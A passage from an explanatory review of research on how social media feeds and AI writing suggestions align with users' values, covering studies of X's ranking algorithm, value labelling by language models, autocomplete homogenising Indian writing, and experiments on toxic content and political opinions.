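Annotators' labels record whether a post is acceptable. To measure a value mismatch directly, researchers also need to know which values each post expresses, what its readers value, and which posts the recommender puts first. Language models can now label the values expressed in large numbers of posts, and several teams have used such labels to compare feeds on X with what users say they value.

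### Labelling and re-ranking posts

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o definitions of Schwartz's 19 narrower values and two posts they had labelled. For each new post, the model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly the text, images and links supported each value. A man's account of how he became a vice-president at Amazon, for example, got 6 for achievement, 5 for independent action and 0 for tradition. Of the 212,663 posts the researchers collected for their second experiment, 94.4 per cent scored above 0 on at least one value.

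Each user then has a weight between −1 and 1 for every value, which the researchers take from a questionnaire or from sliders that the user moves. The posts appear in order of their scores:

Score of post i = Σᵥ wᵥ × rᵢᵥ

Here wᵥ is the user's weight for value v, and rᵢᵥ is the model's rating of post i for that value. Posts with the same score stay in X's original order. X's own formula is also a weighted sum, but of predicted likes, replies and other reactions.

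Suppose a user sets tradition to 1, caring to 0.5 and achievement to −0.5, and leaves the other values at 0. Four posts might score as follows:

| Post | Tradition | Caring | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's recipe for a religious festival | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| An appeal to pay for a neighbour's operation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A joke mocking the festival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
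| A founder's story of selling her company | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3.0 |

The ratings have no negative numbers, so a post that attacks a value gets 0, just like a post that has nothing to do with it. So the joke ranks above the founder's story, although this user might find the joke the most objectionable of the four posts. The method can show a religious group more posts that support tradition, but it cannot lower the rank of posts that ridicule tradition unless those posts also score on a value the group has marked down.

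### Recognising a value-ranked feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first tested whether people could see the effect of the re-ranking. They recruited 141 X users in the United States and gave them a 57-item values questionnaire. In each of four trials, they took about 270 posts from the participant's For You feed, X's main algorithmic feed. They then showed the participant two unlabelled lists of 20 posts side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a single value the participant had rated highly.

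When asked which list contained more of a given value, participants chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They scored 89.7 per cent on caring and 62.0 per cent on independent action. On interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting other people, they scored 47.1 per cent, but on the other form of conformity, obedience to rules, they scored 93.8 per cent. These two scores come from only 17 and 16 trials respectively. The low score on interpersonal conformity matters because Fischer and Schwartz found that conformity stands out in comparisons between countries.

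In the second experiment, 250 American users moved sliders to set their own weights for values and watched the feed change. Some could move only one slider, others up to five or all 19. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed in 72.6 per cent of trials, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. Moving still more sliders did not reduce recognition much further. If participants guessed whenever they could not tell, they actually recognised the feed in about 45 per cent of trials with one slider and 23 per cent with several.

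These results show that the labels and the formula visibly change the feed. The researchers asked participants only which list was which, so the results do not show whether participants liked the new feed better.

### Kendall's rank correlation

A measure of mismatch has to put a number on how far two orders differ. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), does this by taking every possible pair of items and checking whether both orders put the same one first:

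τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. Unrelated orders give 0 on average.

Suppose a feed favours stimulation, achievement, caring and tradition, in that order. The group it serves puts caring first, followed by tradition, stimulation and achievement. Four values make six pairs:

| Pair | First in the feed | First for the group | Agree? |
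|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation and achievement | Stimulation | Stimulation | Yes |
| Caring and tradition | Caring | Caring | Yes |
| Stimulation and caring | Stimulation | Caring | No |
| Stimulation and tradition | Stimulation | Tradition | No |
| Achievement and caring | Achievement | Caring | No |
| Achievement and tradition | Achievement | Tradition | No |

Two pairs agree and four disagree, so τ = (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33.

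Researchers would repeat the calculation for the training population to find out whether its data might be responsible. Suppose its members rank stimulation first, then caring, achievement and tradition. They disagree with the feed only about the order of caring and achievement, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The feed matches their values much better than those of the group it serves. If the training population had also scored −0.33, the feed would conflict equally with both populations' values. The ranking objective would then be a more likely cause, and retraining on the group's own data might change little.

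A real study needs more than four values, because a random order of four gives a τ of −0.33 or lower 37.5 per cent of the time. Schwartz's 19 values make 171 pairs, and a random order of them gives a τ further than 0.33 from zero only about one time in twenty. Researchers should also calculate τ for each person and average the results, because a group's average ranking may describe few of its members.

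### A correlation of 0.06

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used τ to compare orders of posts, not of values. For the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, they compared X's order with the order that each person's weights produced. Across 188 feeds, the average τ was 0.06, which means that the two orders agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs of posts. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

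The researchers conclude that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The correlation shows that X's order is almost no help in predicting the order a user would choose. However, a correlation near zero is not evidence that X works against users' values, which would produce a clearly negative one. Sorting the posts alphabetically by author would also give a result near zero. Labelling errors also pull the correlation towards zero, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger.

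Both orders also used posts that X had already picked from a much larger supply. If X had picked well, a user might be happy with all of them in any order. Because everyone in the experiment lived in the United States, readers cannot tell from the figure whether X suits Americans' values better than other people's.

### Which values X promotes

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also studied how X selects posts, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. This is the study of 715 American users that Petrova's article described. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected posts from the accounts each participant followed and recorded which of them reached the For You feed. This let them calculate which values made a post more likely to appear there.

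They compared these results with participants' own values using Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's, it runs from −1 to 1, but it depends on how many places apart each value is in the two orders. The four-value example gives −0.60 with Spearman's and −0.33 with Kendall's, so figures from the two are not directly comparable.

On average, participants' values correlated at 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.150 with the values that X promoted. People had mostly chosen accounts that suited them, but X tended to promote posts from those accounts that expressed values they held less strongly.

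X promoted posts that supported obeying rules, social stability and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable. By contrast, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in the For You feed. The researchers took this as support for the view that ranking by engagement favours individualistic values. But they had collected no posts from outside the algorithmic feed, so they could not tell whether X promoted pleasure or whether people on X post a lot about it anyway. Epstein and colleagues used posts from followed accounts as a baseline and found that X promoted individualistic values only slightly more than collective ones. It promoted independence and novelty but demoted achievement and power.

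The study also compared Democrats and Republicans on X. The correlation between users' values and what X promoted was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a second study, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. Both groups followed accounts that matched their values equally well, so the difference arose in X's selection of what to promote.

Training on pooled data could explain this. Likes, reposts and replies from all X users fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that learned from those reactions would choose posts for Democrats partly according to other people's values.

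The researchers put more emphasis on replies. Posts that participants liked or reposted usually matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to did not (a correlation of −0.070, compared with 0.056 for Republicans). X's code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X may show them more such posts. The mismatch would then come from the weight on replies rather than from other people's data.

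The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of reactions. If that share applies to the labelled ones, the comparison between the parties depends on about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test.

Users were poor judges of the mismatch. When asked which values X promoted, both Democrats and Republicans gave answers that correlated slightly positively with their own values. A company that relied on asking users whether the feed suits their values would therefore have missed much of the problem.

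### Asking readers about each post

A simpler approach is to ask people whether they want to see a post. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. For each tweet, they said what emotions its author expressed, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

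The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger rose to 0.75. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets (by 0.06), but among political tweets they preferred the most recent ones (by 0.18). The conflict between engagement and stated preference was therefore mostly about politics, and averaging across all topics would have made the algorithm appear to serve readers reasonably well.

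The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

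Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to study which accounts benefited. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones to balance the sample politically. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithm's feed, whichever party the reader supported. Elon Musk, the platform's owner, appeared in the algorithm's feed for 179 of the 376 participants, compared with 94 when tweets were in chronological order.

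The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once the researchers accounted for verification, how agitating an account's tweets were and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it. The algorithm may therefore have promoted provocation rather than conservative opinions as such. Left-leaning readers saw the same feed whichever explanation is right, but the cause matters to anyone trying to correct the imbalance. A model could favour one group's values without representing values at all, because accounts that share them post in a style that gets reactions.

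### A library of 78 values

Schwartz's list might omit what a particular group cares about. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead combines six lists, three from psychology and the others about recommender systems, communities on Reddit and users of the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers started with 145 values and removed those that a model could not identify in a single post, such as diversity of content. They then merged values that often appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

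Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed and has a language model rate each one 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. It ranks the posts with the same weighted sum as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. Ten of 12 people who tried both preferred the full library of values to a single list. In an experiment with 257 users, people with only one list often wanted values it lacked. The full library covered 55 of the 84 requests, but not those for wealth, "queerness" or "cultural values".

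The length of the list changed what people appeared to value. Users who had only one list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they had found more precise terms for what they wanted, such as tolerance or compassion. A study that gave one population a short list and another a long one could therefore find a large difference in values where there was none.

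All participants were in the United States, so their choices would not make a good default for everyone. Of the 44 people with the full library, 43 per cent turned down collectivism and 41 per cent turned down adherence to norms. If a platform used their average weights for new users worldwide, it would export American preferences more directly than it does by pooling clicks. Among the 42 people who had only the Weibo list, no value had an average weight clearly different from zero. This could reflect a cultural difference, but the Weibo definitions came from research on posts by tourism organisations, and participants may not have found them useful.

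The merging step could also hide distinctions that a minority makes between values. Kolluri and colleagues used posts from the feeds of 100 X users and, when two values tended to occur together, kept only one. For example, if respect for elders and religious devotion usually appeared together in those feeds, the list would include only one of them, even though many people in another community might hold one and reject the other.

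### Whose reading of a post counts

Everything so far depends on the labels, and people often disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 English-language posts for the 19 values. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it expressed equality and not tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

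The average correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201. This measure exaggerates the disagreement, because most ratings are 0 and a small change to one can reorder many values, but it is still useful for comparing people with language models. GPT-4o agreed with individual people less (0.165) than they agreed with each other. After training on posts that people had mostly agreed about, it agreed with them more (0.294). A version that also used each person's answers to 25 test questions agreed most (0.334).

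People partly see their own values in what they read. How strongly participants held a value helped predict whether they would find it in a post for eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security. This complicates the 2026 study of X's feed, which used personalised labels of this kind. If someone who cares about achievement tends to see it in posts, the accounts she follows will seem to match her values. This may explain some of the positive correlation of 0.302, but it is harder to see how it could produce the negative correlation with what X promoted.

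Two groups with different values may also read the same post differently. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may overrepresent Western values. They found that its ratings were closer to the average human rating than a typical annotator's were, but the annotators were the Americans from *Whose Values?*, so the test shows only that the model rates English posts roughly as Americans do.

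Suppose Tamil speakers would rate a post about a temple festival 5 for tradition, but the model rates it 2 and rates a post about Thanksgiving dinner 5. A Tamil user who sets tradition to 1 will see the Thanksgiving post first, and the feed will match her values only according to the model's ratings. A researcher using the same ratings to measure mismatch would find plenty of tradition in her feed and might conclude that it suited her.

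Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say such bias is hard to identify because values have no objectively correct labels. But researchers could test whether the model matches one group's readings better than another's by having Tamil speakers and Americans label the same posts, then comparing the model's error for each group. If its average error were 0.9 points for Americans and 1.6 for Tamil speakers, a measured mismatch between Tamil users' feeds and their stated values could be partly due to the model's labelling errors. The researchers would first have to check how much Tamil speakers disagree among themselves, since more disagreement would also raise the error.

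### Holding a value and wanting to see it

The method assumes that people want to see posts expressing the values they hold. The slider experiment supports this only in part. For 93.6 per cent of the 47 participants who could move every slider, the settings correlated positively with their questionnaire answers, but the average correlation was 0.39, so the answers account for roughly 15 per cent of the variation in the settings.

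Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 13 other people to think aloud as they moved the sliders. One cared about protecting nature but turned that value down, because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Another turned achievement up to get more posts about artificial intelligence. Several who used Twitter mainly for work thought the controls were less relevant there. Similarly, a devout Muslim might want few posts about religion on X because the replies are often hostile. Comparing her feed with her answers to a questionnaire about her values would then wrongly suggest a mismatch.

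The slider settings are a better guide to what people want from a feed, but they too may change with experience. Each experiment lasted a single session, and Kolluri and colleagues suggest that users might return to ranking by engagement over time. A trial lasting several months, in which users could switch freely between feeds, would help settle this. Testing whether any of these feeds changes what people believe would require separate experiments.

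### Who sets the weights

The formula works the same way whoever chooses the weights. A government could require a weight of 1 for obedience to rules and −1 for independent thought, which would push critical posts far down every feed without removing any. Users might not notice the change. In the slider experiment, people who had combined several values identified their own feed only 61.5 per cent of the time, even though they had set the weights themselves and saw the feed beside X's version.

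Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the risk that platforms or governments could force values on people, and favour giving users more control. But a platform would then have to store how much weight each user gives each value, and because values correlate with political views, these weights could reveal a dissident's opinions to the authorities. *Whose Values?* warns that advertisers could use value labels to target and persuade people. Someone would also have to decide which values users can choose from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest either a steering committee or an open library to which any community could add values, within certain rules. An open library would be more likely to include a small group's values, but the group would still need a labeller that can interpret its members' posts correctly.

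Users could also shut out everything they disagree with. To prevent this, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people adjust how common a value is in their feed, but only within the range found across the population. Suppose a platform set the limits so that they affected only the most extreme 5 per cent of users at each end. A religious community that made up 2 per cent of users, and wanted more posts about tradition than almost anyone else, would reach the upper limit. Its members could set their own weights only within bounds determined by the majority's preferences.

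## Experiments on what people write, share and believe

A feed can conflict with a group's values without changing the group, if its members scroll past what they dislike and carry on as before. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change what people see and then measure what they do or think. The effects can be of three kinds: exposure (what people see), expression (what they write and share) and belief (what they think). One can change without the others. Someone may see fewer hateful posts but share just as many, or start forwarding jokes about a politician without changing their vote. Milli's comparison of Twitter feeds, for example, measured readers' reactions to tweets but not whether their opinions changed.

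### Indians and Americans writing with the same autocomplete

The most direct evidence on what people write comes from a study of a writing tool. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had always lived in their own country. The two groups differed significantly on eight of Schwartz's ten values, all except benevolence and self-direction.

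Everyone wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Whenever a writer with suggestions paused for a tenth of a second, the software fetched a continuation of up to ten words and showed it in grey, and the writer could press Tab to accept it.

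The model made Western suggestions until the text gave it some Indian context, even though the researchers had not told it to write like an American. Adding that instruction therefore made no noticeable difference when they tried it. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested.

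Like a feed, an autocomplete selects content for people who may differ from those whose data it learned from. Given only the words "My favorite food is", it has about as little information about the writer as a recommender has about a new user, so it suggests what is common in its training data. The experiment also measured how members of the target group express themselves, which studies of feeds rarely record.

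An autocomplete differs from a feed mainly because it puts words directly into the user's text. A feed shows people what others have made, so it can affect their writing only if they remember and imitate what they saw, as the children in Bishkek did when they quoted Russian videos. Suggestions are therefore likely to change writing faster than a feed. A feed can also learn a user's interests over weeks, while this autocomplete worked from the topic and the text so far.

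### How similar the two countries' essays became

To compare the essays, the researchers used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σᵢ aᵢ² × √Σᵢ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if each text had only two numbers, (1, 0) and (1, 1) would score 0.71, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 0.

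Agarwal and colleagues paired every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when both writers worked alone and 0.54 when both had suggestions. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, so a random pair written with suggestions would be more alike than a random pair written without them about 62 per cent of the time. If suggestions had no effect, this would happen 50 per cent of the time.

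This kind of measure can mislead because it is affected by text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined a finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. When they replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups remained, so the measure had mostly been tracking length. The problem is less likely to affect the Indian and American essays because their lengths were similar in all the groups. Liu and Shu also found no cause for concern in one-off comparisons that used models like OpenAI's.

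The statistical test is a bigger weakness. It treated the 2,784 pairs of texts written without suggestions as independent, although only 53 people wrote the texts and each Indian text appears in 29 pairs. These pairs, like the hourly view counts in the TikTok study, contain much less information than the same number of independent observations, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is less certain than the published p-value implies.

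A second test supports the finding. The researchers trained a simple model to tell from the numbers representing an essay whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time for essays written alone and 83.5 per cent for those written with suggestions. For emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9 per cent without suggestions to 60 per cent with them. Always answering "Indian" would have been right 55 per cent of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who had suggestions were Indian. The email figures are rough because each person wrote only one. But people don't need to mention foods or festivals when requesting leave, so the fall suggests that the suggestions also changed their style.

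Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries. Vocabulary may explain part of it. Indians repeated words more than Americans did when writing without suggestions, and this difference disappeared with suggestions.

### Who moved towards whom

Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. Therefore, some of the convergence between the countries probably happened because writers in both took phrases from the same model, whatever culture the phrases came from.

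Agarwal and colleagues tested which group had moved more by comparing texts that one group wrote with suggestions to texts that the other wrote alone. Suggestions brought Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' natural style, and Americans' writing 0.12 closer to Indians'. The difference fits the idea that the model pulls writers towards American habits, but it may also reflect Indians' greater use of the suggestions, which supplied 53 per cent of their text and 42 per cent of Americans'.

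Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier reliance as part of the finding, because groups that trust a tool more will be more exposed to its influence. That reasonably describes what happens to Indian users, but it doesn't show how much a model trained on Indian writing would help. Indians who took half their text from such a model might also end up sounding alike.

### Diwali, biryani and sushi

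One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday. A writer without suggestions described a Malabar-style biryani made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices".

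The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, and different people wrote the essays in each pair. The differences in what people chose to write about are less striking. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, while three of the 36 with suggestions did. The share who chose Christmas was 12.5 per cent without suggestions and 13.9 per cent with them, and the share who chose an Indian public figure was 54 per cent without and 44 per cent with. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so the evidence that suggestions changed Indians' style is stronger than the evidence that they changed their choices.

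The claim that Americans gained more efficiency also depends on how efficiency is measured. Suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35 per cent) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30 per cent), and the difference between the two reductions was not significant. Americans gained more only when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted more of the suggestions in each task (an average of 25 per cent, against 19 per cent for Americans), which lowers Indians' scores on this measure even if each suggestion saved them just as much time. For example, a person who writes 24 words a minute would score 6 after accepting four suggestions but only 4 after accepting six.

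Indians might have gained less per suggestion because they had to correct more of them. They changed at least one suggestion in 63.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 59.4 per cent for Americans. The researchers reported this gap as highly significant, but their test treated 100 random resamplings of the same texts as new data. The spread of those resamplings suggests an uncertainty of about six percentage points, which is larger than the 4.1-point gap.

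### Later writing experiments

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, repeated part of the experiment with 73 Indians and 76 Americans. Indians again relied more on the suggestions than Americans did. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Seeing the chart reduced reliance by an average of 20 per cent. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so it probably made people more careful in general rather than helping them notice particular conflicts. Every participant had suggestions, so the experiment could not test again whether suggestions make the two countries' writing more alike.

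*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect also works in the opposite direction, away from Western habits. In the experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could start from an AI draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. The researchers counted signs of an indirect style, such as apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words.

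When people wrote alone, Japanese emails contained more of these signs than American ones, as expected. The direct draft changed Japanese participants' count by 3.70 per 100 words, while the indirect draft changed it by only 0.23. For Americans, the indirect draft changed the count by 4.90 and the direct draft by 0.53. Americans therefore shifted towards a Japanese style at least as much as Japanese participants shifted towards an American one.

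People edited so little that this result was almost inevitable. On average, between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. A draft sent nearly unchanged keeps its style, so the shift is larger when the draft is further from how the person normally writes. The researchers had also chosen the drafts for their contrast, and they analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which excluded 36 per cent of the Americans but only 3 per cent of the Japanese participants.

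The direct and indirect drafts came from the same three language models, so the experiment varied the style of the text, not the population the models had learned from. But the models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so the language of a prompt can evidently give a model information about the writer's culture. The Indians in the first experiment wrote in English, and GPT-4o might have suggested Christmas less often if they had written in Hindi.

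### An average feed for two million people in India

For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. In February 2023, the app stopped personalising the feeds of about two million randomly chosen users and kept another six million on the usual algorithm for comparison. The main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users who used the app in Hindi.

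TipTop normally picks posts by comparing the user's vector with each post's. For the treated users, it replaced their own vectors with random ones close to the average user's. The new feed, which Kalra describes as random, therefore showed them roughly what would suit a typical Hindi-speaking user, whatever their own tastes, rather than an even sample of everything on the app. A new user gets much the same kind of feed under a pooled model.

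Kalra focused on toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. A post counted as toxic if Google's Perspective model gave its Hindi text a score above 0.2, a threshold that Kalra set by comparing the scores with the judgments of Hindi-reading students. The effects depended heavily on how much toxic content people had seen before the experiment:

| | All users | Fifth who had seen the least | Fifth who had seen the most |
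|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts seen in a month with the usual feed | 19 | 10 | 38 |
| Change in toxic posts seen | −27% | about +30% | −49% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | −20% | no increase | −34% |
| Change in all posts seen | −14% | no fall | −23% |

People who had seen little toxic content got more of it from the average feed, about 13 posts a month instead of 10, because personalisation had been filtering some of it out. A Muslim woman who had always skipped posts attacking Muslims might likewise see more of them if the app stopped using her history. Kalra did not group users by religion in these comparisons, so the figures do not show whether this happened.

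The change also reduced time on the app by 35 per cent, or about two and a half hours a month for the average user. In a later survey, the users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms. A company that gave up personalisation to reduce hate would lose business, and some of its users would probably find similar posts elsewhere.

### Demand for hateful posts

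Treated users saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts but shared only 20 per cent fewer, because they were 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. Kalra concludes that sharing depends mostly on tastes people already have. In Kalra's model of user behaviour, cutting exposure to toxic content by 1 per cent reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 per cent.

That estimate comes from a model that assumes people's tastes are fixed. In the direct comparison, sharing fell by 20 per cent and exposure by 27 per cent. This suggests a larger role for what the app shows people, partly because it includes the effect of people using the app less. The higher rate of sharing also does not necessarily mean that people wanted toxic posts more. Someone who forwards one toxic post a day to a WhatsApp group will share a third of them if the feed contains three, and half if it contains two.

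As in the Deezer study, earlier recommendations may also have shaped these tastes. Kalra measured the tastes from users' behaviour in December 2022, when TipTop was already personalising their feeds.

Kalra (2026), a newer summary of the research in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the fall in exposure mainly to interested users spending less time on the app. Judging by the 2025 figures, the content of the feed seems to have mattered at least as much. The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content viewed 23 per cent fewer posts but 49 per cent fewer toxic ones, so the toxic share of the posts they saw fell by about a third.

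Kalra found that the average feed changed what users saw and, to a lesser extent, what they shared, but found no effect on what they believed. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between those who had been given the average feed and those who had not. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of five percentage points or more.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

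A feed can change political opinions, however. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for those who had.

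The table shows the changes in percentage points, each compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
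| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had almost no effect (0.02). The second comparison had three times as many participants as the first, so a small sample cannot explain the difference. Its margin of error rules out a move back of more than about 0.03.

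The researchers think the accounts people followed explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, and people who had just been switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed. Most long-term users of the algorithm had presumably followed such accounts already, so switching it off did not remove those accounts from their feeds.

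This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which only switched users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, found no change in their political attitudes.

However, X users who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality differences could still contribute. The algorithm also showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations, so some of the change in opinions could have come from seeing less news rather than more activists.

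People's opinions on current issues changed, but their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not. The change seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The algorithm may therefore have made sympathetic readers more conservative on particular issues without persuading opponents.

These participants were active American users of an American platform, not a group foreign to the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that training on another population's data has that effect. X's weights or its owner's decisions could have produced the same tilt in a model trained only on Americans.

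The asymmetry still matters for groups that a pooled model serves badly. Suppose a platform replaced its worldwide model in Kenya with one trained on Kenyan users' data. Existing users would keep the accounts they had followed under the old model, so a seven-week trial might find no change in their opinions even if the old model had influenced them for years. New users would be better subjects because they have not yet followed anyone.

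### How large the effects are

The experiments measured different things, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| Experiment | What people saw | What they wrote, shared or followed | What they believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues: suggestions added | Mostly Western first suggestions | Similarity between countries up 0.44 standard deviations | Effect not tested |
| Kalra: personalisation removed | 27% fewer toxic posts | 20% fewer toxic posts shared | No difference of 5 points or more |
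| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | 20% more conservative posts | 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | The reverse | No significant change | No significant change |

The effect on X users' opinions was small. A randomly chosen person who had been switched to the algorithm would give more conservative answers than one who had stayed on the chronological feed about 53 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the similarity of the essays was 62 per cent. The larger effect is not surprising, because GPT-4o had supplied about half the text in those essays. The X users gave their opinions in a survey, away from the feed, but none of the writing experiments tested whether people kept the new style when they next wrote alone.

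Kalra's finding of no change in beliefs is compatible with the change at X. Kalra took personalisation away from people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they switched the algorithm off. Unchanged beliefs after an algorithm is removed are weak evidence that it never influenced them.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to models trained on different populations. A writing experiment could randomly assign Indian participants to write alone, with suggestions from a model trained mostly on American texts, or with suggestions from an equally capable model trained mostly on Indian texts. Suppose the essays written alone had a similarity of 0.48 to essays that Americans had written alone, and the American model raised this to 0.54. If the Indian model raised it to 0.53, most of the convergence would come from using suggestions at all. If the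 Indian model raised it only to 0.49, most of the convergence would come from the American model's training texts.

The randomised trial that TikTok's joint venture could run would be a similar test for a feed, but it would have to last long enough for people to start following the accounts that each model showed them.

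## Company documents and human rights investigations of Facebook

Experiments like these change the feeds of selected users for a few weeks, so they cannot show how parties and publishers change what they post when a platform changes everyone's feed at once. Facebook made such a change in 2018, and its employees described some of the consequences in internal memos. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave copies of the memos to the press and to American regulators, shortly before the company renamed itself Meta.

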